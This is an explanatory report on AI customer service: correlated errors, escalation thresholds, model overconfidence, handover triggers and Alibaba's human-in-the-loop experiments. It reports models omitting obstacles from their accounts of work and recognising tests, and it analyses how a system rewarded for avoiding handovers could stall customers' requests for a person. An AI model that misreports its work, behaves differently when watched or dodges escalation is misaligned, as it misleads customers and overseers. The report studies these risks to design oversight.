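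In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there can be a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever its rival does, even though the two firms together would make worse hires than if both had used recruiters.

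The proof starts with two firms using the same hiring algorithm, which is just accurate enough that either firm would do equally well if it alone switched to its own recruiter. If one firm switches and its rival then does too, the rival picks less accurately and leaves better candidates behind, so the first firm does better than when both used the algorithm. The same is true for the rival. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, both firms prefer it, but they are still worse off than if both used their own recruiters.

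This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for the other firm. If both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own recruiter would have judged the candidates independently.

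In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often every decision-maker fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen if the failures were independent. A ratio above 1 means that failures are concentrated on the same people. In their experiments, models that shared training data reliably had higher ratios. Building models on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

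Critics, usually citing hiring and lending, worry that if firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that most such objections fail. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even with a shared ranking, a runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, since outcomes can be traced to a single ranking.

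They find objections about information more convincing, because independent decision-makers together know more than any one of them does and try more things. In their simulations, separate groups that each chose what looked best from their own experience identified the better of two options more often than people who all shared the same experience.

But they add that human errors are correlated too. A single algorithm could also combine many independent assessments, and in their hiring simulations this did slightly better than letting the firms decide separately. But they doubt it would be practical, because the company would have to keep collecting the separate assessments. The correlations among language models' errors suggest another difficulty, since combining assessments helps little when most of them contain the same mistake.

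### From many firms to one company

The hiring theorem itself does not apply to a customer service team. It depends on firms competing for the same candidates, but the online shop's customers don't compete for refunds, since giving one customer a refund doesn't prevent another from getting one.

Nothing limits how many valid refund requests an AI system can refuse, so the best defence of monoculture doesn't apply here. That defence relies on a fixed number of jobs, which limits how many applicants a shared algorithm can exclude. Hedden and Raghavan concede that it also fails for film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor and a shared ranking would exclude more people.

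The customer is also worse off than the job applicant in one way. A rejected applicant can try another employer, but a customer who is owed money can get it only from the shop that owes it. Asking another employee was often her easiest way to get a second opinion, and replacing the team with one AI system largely removes that option.

The measure of repeated failure also applies to one customer who makes contact several times, if each contact counts as a new decision-maker. For a customer who asks twice, it is the chance that both answers are wrong, divided by what that chance would be if the errors were independent. This ratio equals 1 + r(1 − p)/p, where p is the error rate and r is the correlation between the two errors. With a 5% error rate, it is 1 for independent human agents, 2.9 for a correlation of 0.1, and 20 for an AI system that always gives the same answer. In the last two runs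 of the Gemini system, the ratio was about 6. The same customers may also get wrong answers on several topics, for example if the AI system often misinterprets the way they write.

When the human agent at the shop paid the refund as a goodwill gesture, the agent was in effect running a small experiment, though nobody recorded the result. An AI system that always refuses produces no evidence about what happens when the shop pays. The company can get that evidence if someone thinks to test another solution on a few contacts, which is a better experiment than an unrecorded favour.

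The shop clearly has one advantage over employers that share a hiring algorithm, because it is responsible for every answer its AI system gives. None of those employers sees the whole pattern of rejections or is responsible for it.

### The case for uniform answers

If an AI system makes the same error every time it explains a policy, the error is easy to reproduce, and a reviewer who knows the policy can find it by reading one conversation about that policy. If human agents give the wrong answer in 5% of these conversations, the reviewer has to read 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

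The company can find such errors before any customer does. If the AI system always answers a question the same way, asking it each of the 100 policy questions once reveals every policy it has misread. Testing 200 human agents as thoroughly would take 20,000 questions.

Random review of real contacts doesn't have the same advantage, at least for finding the first error. If reviewers check 300 of the 10,000 contacts a day, every wrong answer has a 3% chance of being in the sample, no matter who gave it. It therefore takes about 100 wrong answers on our policy question to have a 95% chance of catching one. The AI system that misread the policy gives that many in one day, and the human team in 20 days. The reviewers catch the AI system's error sooner, but by then about as many customers have had a wrong answer as with the human team.

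A wrong answer from a human agent shows only that one person misread the policy, though in the example about nine others have too. A wrong answer from the AI system reveals a problem that affects every customer, and one correction can fix it for all of them. The harm such a mistake does over a year therefore depends mostly on how long it goes uncorrected.

Inconsistent treatment is also an error in itself, because if two customers have the same claim and only one gets a refund, the company has treated at least one of them wrongly. Variation between agents also rewards persistence. If each human agent independently has a 5% chance of granting a refund that a customer is not entitled to, a customer who tries five agents has a 23% chance of getting it. Honest customers who accept the first refusal get nothing.

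Some philosophers think chance should play some part in deciding who gets something when several people have claims to it and only one can have it. Hedden and Raghavan discuss John Broome's view that people with equal claims should then have equal chances. But a company can pay a refund to everyone who is entitled to one, so it has no reason to let the result depend on who answers the phone.

These advantages are weaker for errors that appear only sometimes. If an AI system misreads a policy only when a customer mentions a gift, or in one run out of twenty, the company will probably miss the error if it asks the question once. It should ask the system each important question many times in different wordings, including some taken from real customers. If an error occurs independently in 5% of runs, 59 attempts give the company a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

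An error can also be easy to find and still go uncorrected. New York City's chatbot for business owners told users that they could refuse to accept cash, which a city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. According to *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), reporters from The Markup and THE CITY exposed such answers in 2024 by asking the chatbot questions. Readers then tried it and kept getting wrong answers. The city administration said the chatbot would improve over time, and it was still running in January 2026, when the new mayor planned to shut it down.

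## Deciding when the AI system should hand a case to a person

Testing before launch will not reveal every policy the AI system misreads, and customers will ask things nobody thought to test. The company therefore needs a rule for when the system should answer and when it should hand the conversation to a human agent. The system should hand over some conversations so that fewer of its mistakes reach customers, but handing over all of them would save no work.

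### When a handover is worth its cost

The system first forms an answer, then estimates the chance that the answer is right, and hands the case to a person if that chance is below a threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the best threshold from two costs. A handover costs H, which covers the human agent's time and could also include the customer's wait. A wrong answer costs a larger amount, E, and a right answer costs nothing.

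If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Handing over costs H in every case, so it is cheaper when H < (1 − p)E, which is the same as

p < 1 − H/E

The system should answer a case itself when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 1 − (handover cost ÷ error cost). If a handover costs 5 and an error costs 50, the threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. When the system has an 80% chance of being right, answering costs 10 on average, twice as much as a handover. At 95%, answering costs 2.50 on average, so the system should answer.

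The formula assumes that the human agent always gets the case right. If human agents get a share h of these cases wrong, a handover costs H + hE, and the threshold drops by h. A 5% human error rate would lower it to 85%. On the Medicare billing lines that GAO audited, where 96% of answers fell short, no handover would have been worth paying for.

The system also needs a good estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. If the system overstates p by ten percentage points, the correct threshold of 90% in effect becomes 80%.

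### Answers that will be repeated

This formula treats each case separately, but an AI system that misreads a policy will give the next customer the same wrong answer. *Act or Escalate?* does not include the following extension. Suppose 20 customers will ask a new question before anyone notices a wrong answer. If the system has misread the policy and answers them all, the errors cost 20 × 50, or 1,000. If it hands over the first case and the company adds the human agent's answer to its documents, one handover costing 5 settles the question for all 20. The threshold therefore rises to 1 − 5/1,000, or 99.5%. For n customers, it is 1 − H/(nE).

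In the earlier example, the AI system had a 5% chance of misreading each of 100 policies. If it is 95% sure of every answer, it is always above the ordinary threshold of 90% and never hands a policy question to a person. It misreads five policies on average, and if 20 customers receive each wrong answer, the errors cost 5,000. Handing the first contact about each policy to a person would cost 500.

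Once a person has settled a question, the company learns nothing new from handing it over again, so the threshold for that question goes back to 90%. New kinds of question should therefore have a stricter rule than familiar ones.

The stricter rule only makes sense if the company records the human agent's answer where the AI system will find it. Otherwise the 20 customers need 20 handovers, which brings the threshold back to 90%. The rule also applies only when the system misreads the policy. If the system understands the policy but makes a random slip in one conversation out of 20, a person's ruling on one case won't prevent later slips.

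An AI system that has no memory of other customers can't tell by itself whether a question is new. The company has to keep a list of questions that a person has answered or checked, and software has to compare each incoming question with the list. The software can miss a new question that resembles an old one. For example, a question about returning a gift may look like any other question about a return.

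A company can justify less caution on a familiar topic by checking the system's past answers. To be 95% confident that the system is right at least 90% of the time, the company needs to check 29 random answers on the topic and find no errors. To be equally confident that the system is right at least 99.5% of the time, it needs to check 598 and find none. A new kind of question has no past answers to check, which is another reason to give the first few to a person.

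### Where models put the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested what eight language models from four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral) do when nobody sets a threshold for them. In the four main tasks, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user had rated higher. A fifth task, used as a side check, covered moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the models escalated at least 68% of those cases.

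Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. In most runs the model also got a hint about how predictable the case was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different accuracy figures in the hint and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

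All eight models escalated less when the hint gave a higher accuracy, but their implicit thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, had a threshold of 91%. In the Qwen family, the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% against the smaller model's 56%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had estimated thresholds above 100%, which means they tended to escalate even very predictable cases. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. These figures are approximate because they come from straight lines fitted to the escalation rates, which did not fall steadily for several models.

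A threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a handover, and 91% is right if it costs 11 times as much. If a handover costs 5 and an error costs 50, GPT-5-nano's threshold would have been close to the best one by luck. A company that then switched to GPT-5-mini because it was more capable would have started treating errors as if they cost about 11 rather than 50.

The researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%.

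GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A customer service system's confidence could be just as uneven, for example too low on deliveries and too high on warranties, so a company should compare confidence with accuracy separately for each topic.

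Simple instructions helped some of the models. The researchers told two of them that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also tried letting the models reason longer before deciding. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the best policy.

| Model | Neither | Cost instruction | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
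| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

A company can try both changes in an afternoon. But with the accuracy in the hint and the costs in the instructions, the Qwen model only had to compare two numbers, and it still got about one decision in five wrong.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of training. When they removed the hint, its share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right.

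None of these tasks was customer service, where an answer can be partly right and the harm an error does varies from customer to customer. The thresholds will also be different for newer models. But the experiment with the hint suggests that a company should give the system an accuracy figure that doesn't come from the model itself. The company could check a sample of past answers on each topic and tell the system, for instance, that 87% of its answers about warranties were right.

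### Guessing and unreported obstacles in current models

The newest models also differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the research firm Artificial Analysis. One of its measures, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions that the model answered partially or declined to answer.

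Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers a revised set of questions from October 2026, lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November measurements of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The most accurate model can still be the more expensive choice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October ranking, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got 22% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 4.5% wrong. If every partial or missing answer led to a handover, 100 such questions would cost 1,150 with Fable and about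 410 with Carbon, at the same costs of 5 per handover and 50 per error. Fable would be cheaper only if an error cost less than about 8.

These rates won't carry over directly to customer service, because the test measures what a model recalls, while a customer service system can look things up in the company's documents. But they do show that a company can't assume a strong model will indicate when the documents don't contain the answer. The company can test this by removing some policies from the documents and asking the system about them.

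A new model may also need a new test. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54% (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). Earlier that September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found a much bigger drop, from 92% to 51%, between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor. Both results came from the older set of questions, so neither can be compared with the November figures.

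An improvement in the model can cause problems if nobody plans for the extra handovers. When the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers falls from 92% to 51%, the share on which it holds back rises from 8% to 49%. If the system hands over a case whenever the model holds back, human agents will suddenly receive about six times as many of these cases.

Besides guessing, a system can hide a problem by leaving it out of its account of what it did. In two tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, as the commentator Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*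 (2026). A model that recognises tests may report obstacles more reliably during them than with real customers.

In the online shop, the refund tool might fail while the system tells the customer that her money is on its way. An instruction to hand over any task the system can't complete would not help her, because it relies on the system to report the failure. It is safer to have ordinary software read the tool's error log and start the handover. Any rule that depends on what the system reports about itself, including its confidence, has the same weakness.

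### Comparing the triggers

Companies can also base handovers on the topic, the amount of money involved, signs of frustration or a customer's request for a person. But the AI system could apply the shop's wrong refund rule, which counted 30 days from the order date, without triggering any of these handovers.

| Trigger | Why it can miss the wrong refund rule | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
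| Stated confidence | The system has read the faulty document correctly and has no reason for doubt | Answers given with 95% confidence are right much less often than that |
| Topic list | Returns are routine, so nobody put them on the list | Complaints keep arriving about topics that are not on the list |
| Money limit | A refusal pays out nothing | Many payments fall just below the limit |
| Detected frustration | Customers who believe the refusal stay calm | People who read the conversations disagree with the detector |
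| Customer request | Customers who believe the refusal don't ask for a person | Customers ask several times, or leave soon after asking |

A topic list is easy to understand, and the inventory of what the human team caught is a good source for it. But the list can only contain problems that somebody has already thought of. A language model often has to decide which topic a message belongs to, and it may not recognise fraud when the customer only asks what a payment was for.

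Money limits work well against single large overpayments. If a person must approve every refund above 100, the system can't wrongly pay out 500 at once. But it can make 20 wrong refunds of 40, which cost 800, and a customer may learn to split a large claim into small ones. A limit on the weekly total for each customer and each kind of refund would catch more of this. Refusals need a separate limit based on the amount the customer asked for.

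NatWest, a British bank, has tested handovers based on what customers write. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sorts their cases. A separate component, also built on a language model, is designed to detect customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable and direct them to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. On a set of trigger phrases, above 90% of its handovers were needed (precision), and it made above 90% of the handovers that were needed (recall).

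Precision can be much lower in a live service, where few customers need this kind of handover. Suppose half of the test cases needed one, and both figures were exactly 90%. The detector then wrongly flags 10% of the customers who don't need a handover. If 100 out of 10,000 customers a day do need one, it finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 990 others, so only about 8% of its handovers are needed. A company should therefore test the detector on a random sample of its real conversations before deciding how many human agents it needs.

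Frustration is harder to detect. Atreya and colleagues had experts and a language model give yes-or-no ratings of the same conversations. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer was likely to be frustrated, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The researchers suggest that people may need to check emotionally nuanced cases. If frustration triggers a handoff, angry customers will also reach a person faster than polite customers with the same problem, and some customers will learn to act angry.

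A customer's request for a person is the easiest handover trigger to get right, because the company doesn't have to guess what the customer wants. In some places, customers also have a legal right to reach a person. Some customers will ask before describing a problem that the system could have solved, but the cost of those handovers is easy to see, unlike the harm done when a customer believes a wrong answer.

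A customer's objection, like the one that exposed the shop's wrong rule, can also be a reason to hand over a case. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and customers object to 4% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They would then object to 38 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so an objection lowers the chance that the answer was right from 95% to about 66%, well below the 90% threshold. Handing over all 58 cases would cost 290 and catch errors worth 1,000. These percentages are made up, but customers often know things that are missing from the company's documents, so their objections can reveal errors that don't show up in the system's confidence.

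Simply asking the system to reconsider is a poor substitute, as the case of the doubled loyalty points showed.

### A system rewarded for avoiding handovers

Many companies track the self-service rate, the share of contacts that end without a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. If developers adjust the system to raise this rate, or a supplier's fee depends on it, avoiding a handover counts as a success even when the customer has accepted a wrong answer.

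The threshold formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the company gives the system a penalty of 5 for each handover (H) and 50 for each error (E), but only a share d of the errors is discovered. A system that minimises its recorded penalties will use a threshold of 1 − H/(dE). If every error is discovered, the threshold is 90%. If one in five is discovered, it falls to 50%. If only one in ten is, it falls to zero, and the system gains nothing by handing over any case.

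Such a system could put off a customer's request for a person without refusing it outright, by asking another clarifying question, suggesting a help article or promising that somebody will look into the matter. Each of these can be appropriate, so the delaying is hard to spot in a single conversation. A customer who gives up raises the self-service rate just as much as one whose problem is solved.

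The pattern is easier to see across many conversations. Customers ask for a person more times before they get one, handovers come later in the conversation, and the self-service rate rises together with the number of repeat contacts about the same issue. Software can also enforce some handovers without involving the language model, for example by connecting customers to a person when they clearly ask for one.

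A better reward would count both kinds of mistake. A person could review a random sample of conversations, including those that no trigger picked out, and subtract 50 from the system's reward for each wrong answer and 5 for each handover. A system that maximises this reward would use the 90% threshold, because errors would count even when customers don't complain.

The cost of a handover also depends on how many human agents are left. If long waits raise that cost from 5 to 15, the threshold drops to 70%, and an AI system following the formula would give customers answers with up to a 30% chance of being wrong.

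## Making sure the person who takes over can put things right

A handover helps a customer only if the human agent who takes over can still solve the problem. The best evidence on when handovers work comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an AI system answered some customers while human agents supervised it.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024. It involved 647 human agents, all remote gig workers, and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks everybody worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen agents supervised the AI system, while the other 345 carried on without it.

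The AI system handled only chats that Alibaba classed as AI-eligible, meaning standard problems with a set procedure. These made up 5.8% of all chats in the experiment. Agents in the AI group could watch these chats and take over at any time, and they answered all their other customers themselves. Monitoring software also checked each AI chat for signs of frustration and requests beyond the system's abilities. If it found either, it transferred the chat to the supervising agent, who had to finish it.

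Average ratings of AI-eligible chats fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The chats also became about 15.5% shorter (the researchers report this as 16.8%, the change in log duration). The share of customers who returned about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly.

That last result does not rule out harm. The estimated increase was 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error ran from a decrease of about 0.6 points to an increase of about 5.2. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

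In the chats that supervising agents handled themselves, ratings rose slightly, by 0.091 points, and the agents switched away to other conversations less often. Across all chats, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, but only because the AI system handled so few chats. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would fall once the system took more than about 18% of chats. The gain might grow as the system relieves agents of more work, but a company that replaces most of its team would have few chats handled by people left to improve.

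### What happened after each kind of handover

Wang and colleagues also sorted 11,069 of the AI system's chats by whether and why a person took over. They matched each with a similar chat that an agent without the AI system handled from start to finish. The table shows the differences within these pairs, with durations converted to ordinary percentages.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
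|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover: the request was beyond the system | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Emotional handover: the software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| The human agent took over before any alarm | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.86 |

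A person had to step in for 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had picked them as suitable for AI. Technical handovers took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as those who had a human agent throughout, and no more likely to contact the company again. Matching on repeat contacts is a modest standard, because 43% of all chats in the experiment led to one.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised results because the study randomised which agents got the AI system, not which kind of handover each chat ended in. The matching used only what Alibaba knew at the start of a chat, such as the topic, the tone of the customer's first message and the agent's past performance. A chat counted as an emotional handover because the customer became frustrated later, while many of the matched customers probably stayed calm. Some of the 0.93-point drop therefore comes from comparing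 frustrated customers with calmer ones, not from how well the handover worked.

Chats without a handover should have the opposite bias, towards higher ratings, because nothing seemed to go wrong in them. Yet their ratings still fell by 0.86 points. Weighting each group by its share of chats gives a total drop of about 0.45 points, close to the randomised result. Chats without a handover account for two-thirds of that drop, and emotional handovers for less than a fifth. Better handovers alone would therefore have recovered less than half of the lost ratings.

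Repeat contacts did not rise for the chats the AI system finished alone, so Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how it communicated. They may be right, but repeat contacts are as ambiguous here as they were at Klarna.

### Why late handovers went worst

Emotional handovers usually came late in the chat. Judging by average message counts, the AI system and the customer had gone back and forth about three times before a technical handover and about seven times before an emotional one. By then the customer was angrier, and the human agent had more to read and more to make up for.

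The agents also seem to have tried less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional handover and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model scored what they wrote, and its scores agreed closely with those of human reviewers on a sample of 500 chats. By these scores, agents took the initiative in 44% of emotional handovers and 58% of technical ones. After emotional handovers, they also asked fewer useful questions and their solutions were less specific, although they showed about as much empathy.

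Wang and colleagues explain this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect that nothing they do will help. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that agents know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. Other possible reasons are that the AI system had already asked the obvious questions or that the customer had stopped answering. Alibaba also paid agents for AI-eligible chats only by number, while pay for other chats depended on quality too. This gave agents little reason to persist with a difficult customer, but it can't explain the difference by itself because the same pay rule applied to technical handovers.

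When agents took over before any alarm, customers were about nine percentage points less likely to come back than after an emotional handover. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap in ratings, about 0.4 points, could be. Agents also chose which chats to take over, and they may have picked the ones they could fix.

Early takeover is still probably worth trying, and a company can test it. When the software first detects mild frustration in a chat, it could randomly choose whether to hand the chat to a person immediately or wait for the usual alarm, with half of the chats in each group. If the early group has fewer repeat contacts and wrong answers, the extra handovers may be worth their cost.

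The experiment tested supervision for 17 days, with agents who still spent most of their time on ordinary service. It did not test full replacement, where the person who takes over may not have answered a routine question for months. The AI system dates from 2024 and handled simple chats, so the share of technical handovers is weak evidence about current systems. Reaching an angry customer too late is a problem that probably depends less on which model is used.

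### When the AI system only advises

In other experiments, human agents stayed in charge of every conversation and received suggestions from AI. These experiments show how AI affects the people a company would rely on after a handover.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports the final results of the study of more than 5,000 support agents. The AI assistant raised productivity by 15%. Customers' requests for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 600 to about 450 per 10,000 chats.

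Agents resolved a slightly larger share of issues with the assistant, so much of the fall in requests for a manager probably reflects better service. But customers also ask for a manager to get past an agent who keeps repeating a wrong rule, and polite, fluent replies might discourage them from asking even when the answer is wrong. A company that sees a similar fall should check whether wrong answers have also become rarer.

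The assistant also made agents write more alike. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the chats of high-skill and low-skill agents on a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. The similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, while one agent's chats from different months scored 0.67. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and they did not measure whether agents made the same mistakes. If agents do copy the assistant's mistakes along with its wording, a customer who asks a second agent is less likely to hear a different answer.

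*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with another assistant of this kind, which suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Service became faster and ratings rose, but the share of customers who came back within three days did not change significantly. Customers also wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures, which saves them effort but leaves the agent with less evidence that could contradict the AI's diagnosis.

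The top fifth of agents got lower ratings with the AI assistant, and more of their customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues doubt that these agents trusted the AI too much, since they used it less than others and were more sceptical of it. The assistant seems to have interrupted their way of working, and they spent more time in other chats before returning to the customer. A company that keeps only its best agents should therefore test whether AI suggestions help them, and let them turn the suggestions off.

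AI suggestions seem to help human agents least when something has already gone wrong. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats at an American company. Agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and customers' messages became more positive, but their tone barely improved when they were complaining again about the same problem.

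The statistics in the web appendices to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) indicate that the difference between repeat complaints and other chats could be due to chance, but the messages are more informative. On repeat complaints, AI suggestions led agents to give more information but no more solutions. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of a new fulfilment centre. The AI traced the cause and the agent offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company would do about the underlying problem.

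When a human agent replied very quickly just after a chatbot had failed to understand a customer, the customer suspected that the chatbot was still answering. Slower replies improved customers' mood in these cases. Instead of waiting, the agent could start by mentioning a detail from the conversation, which takes less time, but the experiment did not test this.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them enough. It matters whenever a person is supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes, because a reviewer who approves everything adds cost without catching any of them.

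Two customer service studies found possible signs of over-reliance on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed the assistant more over time, even though the quality of their chats slipped slightly. They may have relied on it too much, but they may also have valued the time saved. Zhang and Narayandas found that agents copied more suggestions word for word as the day went on, with the share copied about 2.7 percentage points higher after 50 more conversations. The researchers suspect fatigue. However, copying a good suggestion is not a mistake, and neither study measured how often agents accepted a wrong one.

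Ni and colleagues cite similar findings from outside customer service. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that people often put in less effort as AI tools improve, and in two studies from 2026, people gave algorithmic predictions too much weight, especially when the system seemed accurate. If this holds for customer service, supervisors will miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. For example, if the system's error rate fell from 10% to 5%, but the share of errors that supervisors caught fell from 60% to 20%, customers would still receive wrong answers 4% of the time.

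A company can measure the bias by planting mistakes. Where agents approve replies before customers see them, software can occasionally insert a wrong reply and block it if the agent approves it. If agents catch 45 of 60 planted mistakes, their true catch rate is probably between 64% and 86%. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, such as a refund refused a few days too early, because agents will easily spot absurd ones. It is also a warning sign if agents approve replies faster than they could read them, or approve nearly everything.

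After a handover, the bias can lead the agent to believe the AI system's account of the case. If the agent's screen opens with "customer is outside the refund period", the agent has little reason to look up the delivery date. It would be safer to show the delivery date and the terms of sale before the AI system's conclusion.

### What the person needs to see, and to be allowed to do

Wang and colleagues print a transcript that shows why the person who takes over needs to be able to correct the AI system's errors. A customer had paid 653 for an order and received a refund of only 598. The AI system replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. The human agent who took over asked the customer to confirm the order number, found a service fee that the customer had not claimed, and refunded the rest.

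The agent solved the case by checking the order instead of relying on the AI system's answer. But the customer had to repeat the amount, which was already in the chat. A useful handover would have shown the agent the order, both amounts, what the AI system had told the customer and the reason for the transfer. Software should copy payments and other actions from the company's records into the handover, because a summary written by the AI system may leave out a failed step.

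The agent also needs time to read. Reading seven earlier exchanges at ten seconds each takes more than a minute. After emotional handovers, Alibaba's agents took an average of 21 seconds to reply to a message. The first reply may have taken longer, but an agent with several customers waiting will be tempted to skim. A short summary helps if each claim in it links to the message or record it came from.

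Information about a case is of little use to the person who takes over unless they also have the authority to put things right. Alibaba's human agents followed the same standard procedures as the AI system, so they could correct its mistakes in applying a procedure, but not a procedure that was itself wrong. At the online shop whose guidance counted 30 days from the order date, a person bound by the same guidance would also have refused.

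The shop could let an agent pay any refund up to 100 that the terms of sale support, even if the guidance says otherwise. Each of these payments should trigger a report to the person who owns the guidance, so that the rule gets corrected too. At least one person on each shift should also be able to stop the AI system from answering on a topic while somebody investigates. Stopping it for an hour by mistake causes some extra handovers, but that is less harmful than leaving a wrong rule in place, which can mislead everyone who asks during that hour.

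If agents rarely change the AI system's answer, they may lack the authority to do so, or the system may nearly always be right. To find out which, the company can take a sample of handovers where the agent confirmed a refusal and compare the refusals with the terms of sale. If many of the refusals were wrong, the agents either lack authority or aren't checking its answers.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

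A company can have specialists who only supervise the AI system, or it can have every agent combine supervision with ordinary service, as Alibaba did. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice frustration sooner and step in more willingly, but also to lose touch with ordinary problems and wear out, because so many of their customers would already be angry. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for people in such roles. The experiment had no group of specialists, so these views are informed opinion.

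How much specialists would notice depends on how many conversations they watch. An average chat in the experiment lasted 462 seconds and contained about seven exchanges. Chats that the AI system finished alone took roughly half as long, so a new exchange came about every 33 seconds. If reading and judging an exchange takes ten seconds, one person can follow three such chats in full. Someone in charge of 20 would see about one exchange in six, and fewer if they also had to take over a chat.

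Alibaba's agents already handled about three chats at once when they wrote everything themselves. Because the AI system finishes a chat in about half the time, a supervisor who reads everything could cover at most twice as many customers as before, and fewer once handovers take up time. If a company expects one person to replace ten, nobody will see most conversations as they happen. The supervisor should then focus on actions that are hard to undo, such as closing an account, which the system can hold until a person approves them.

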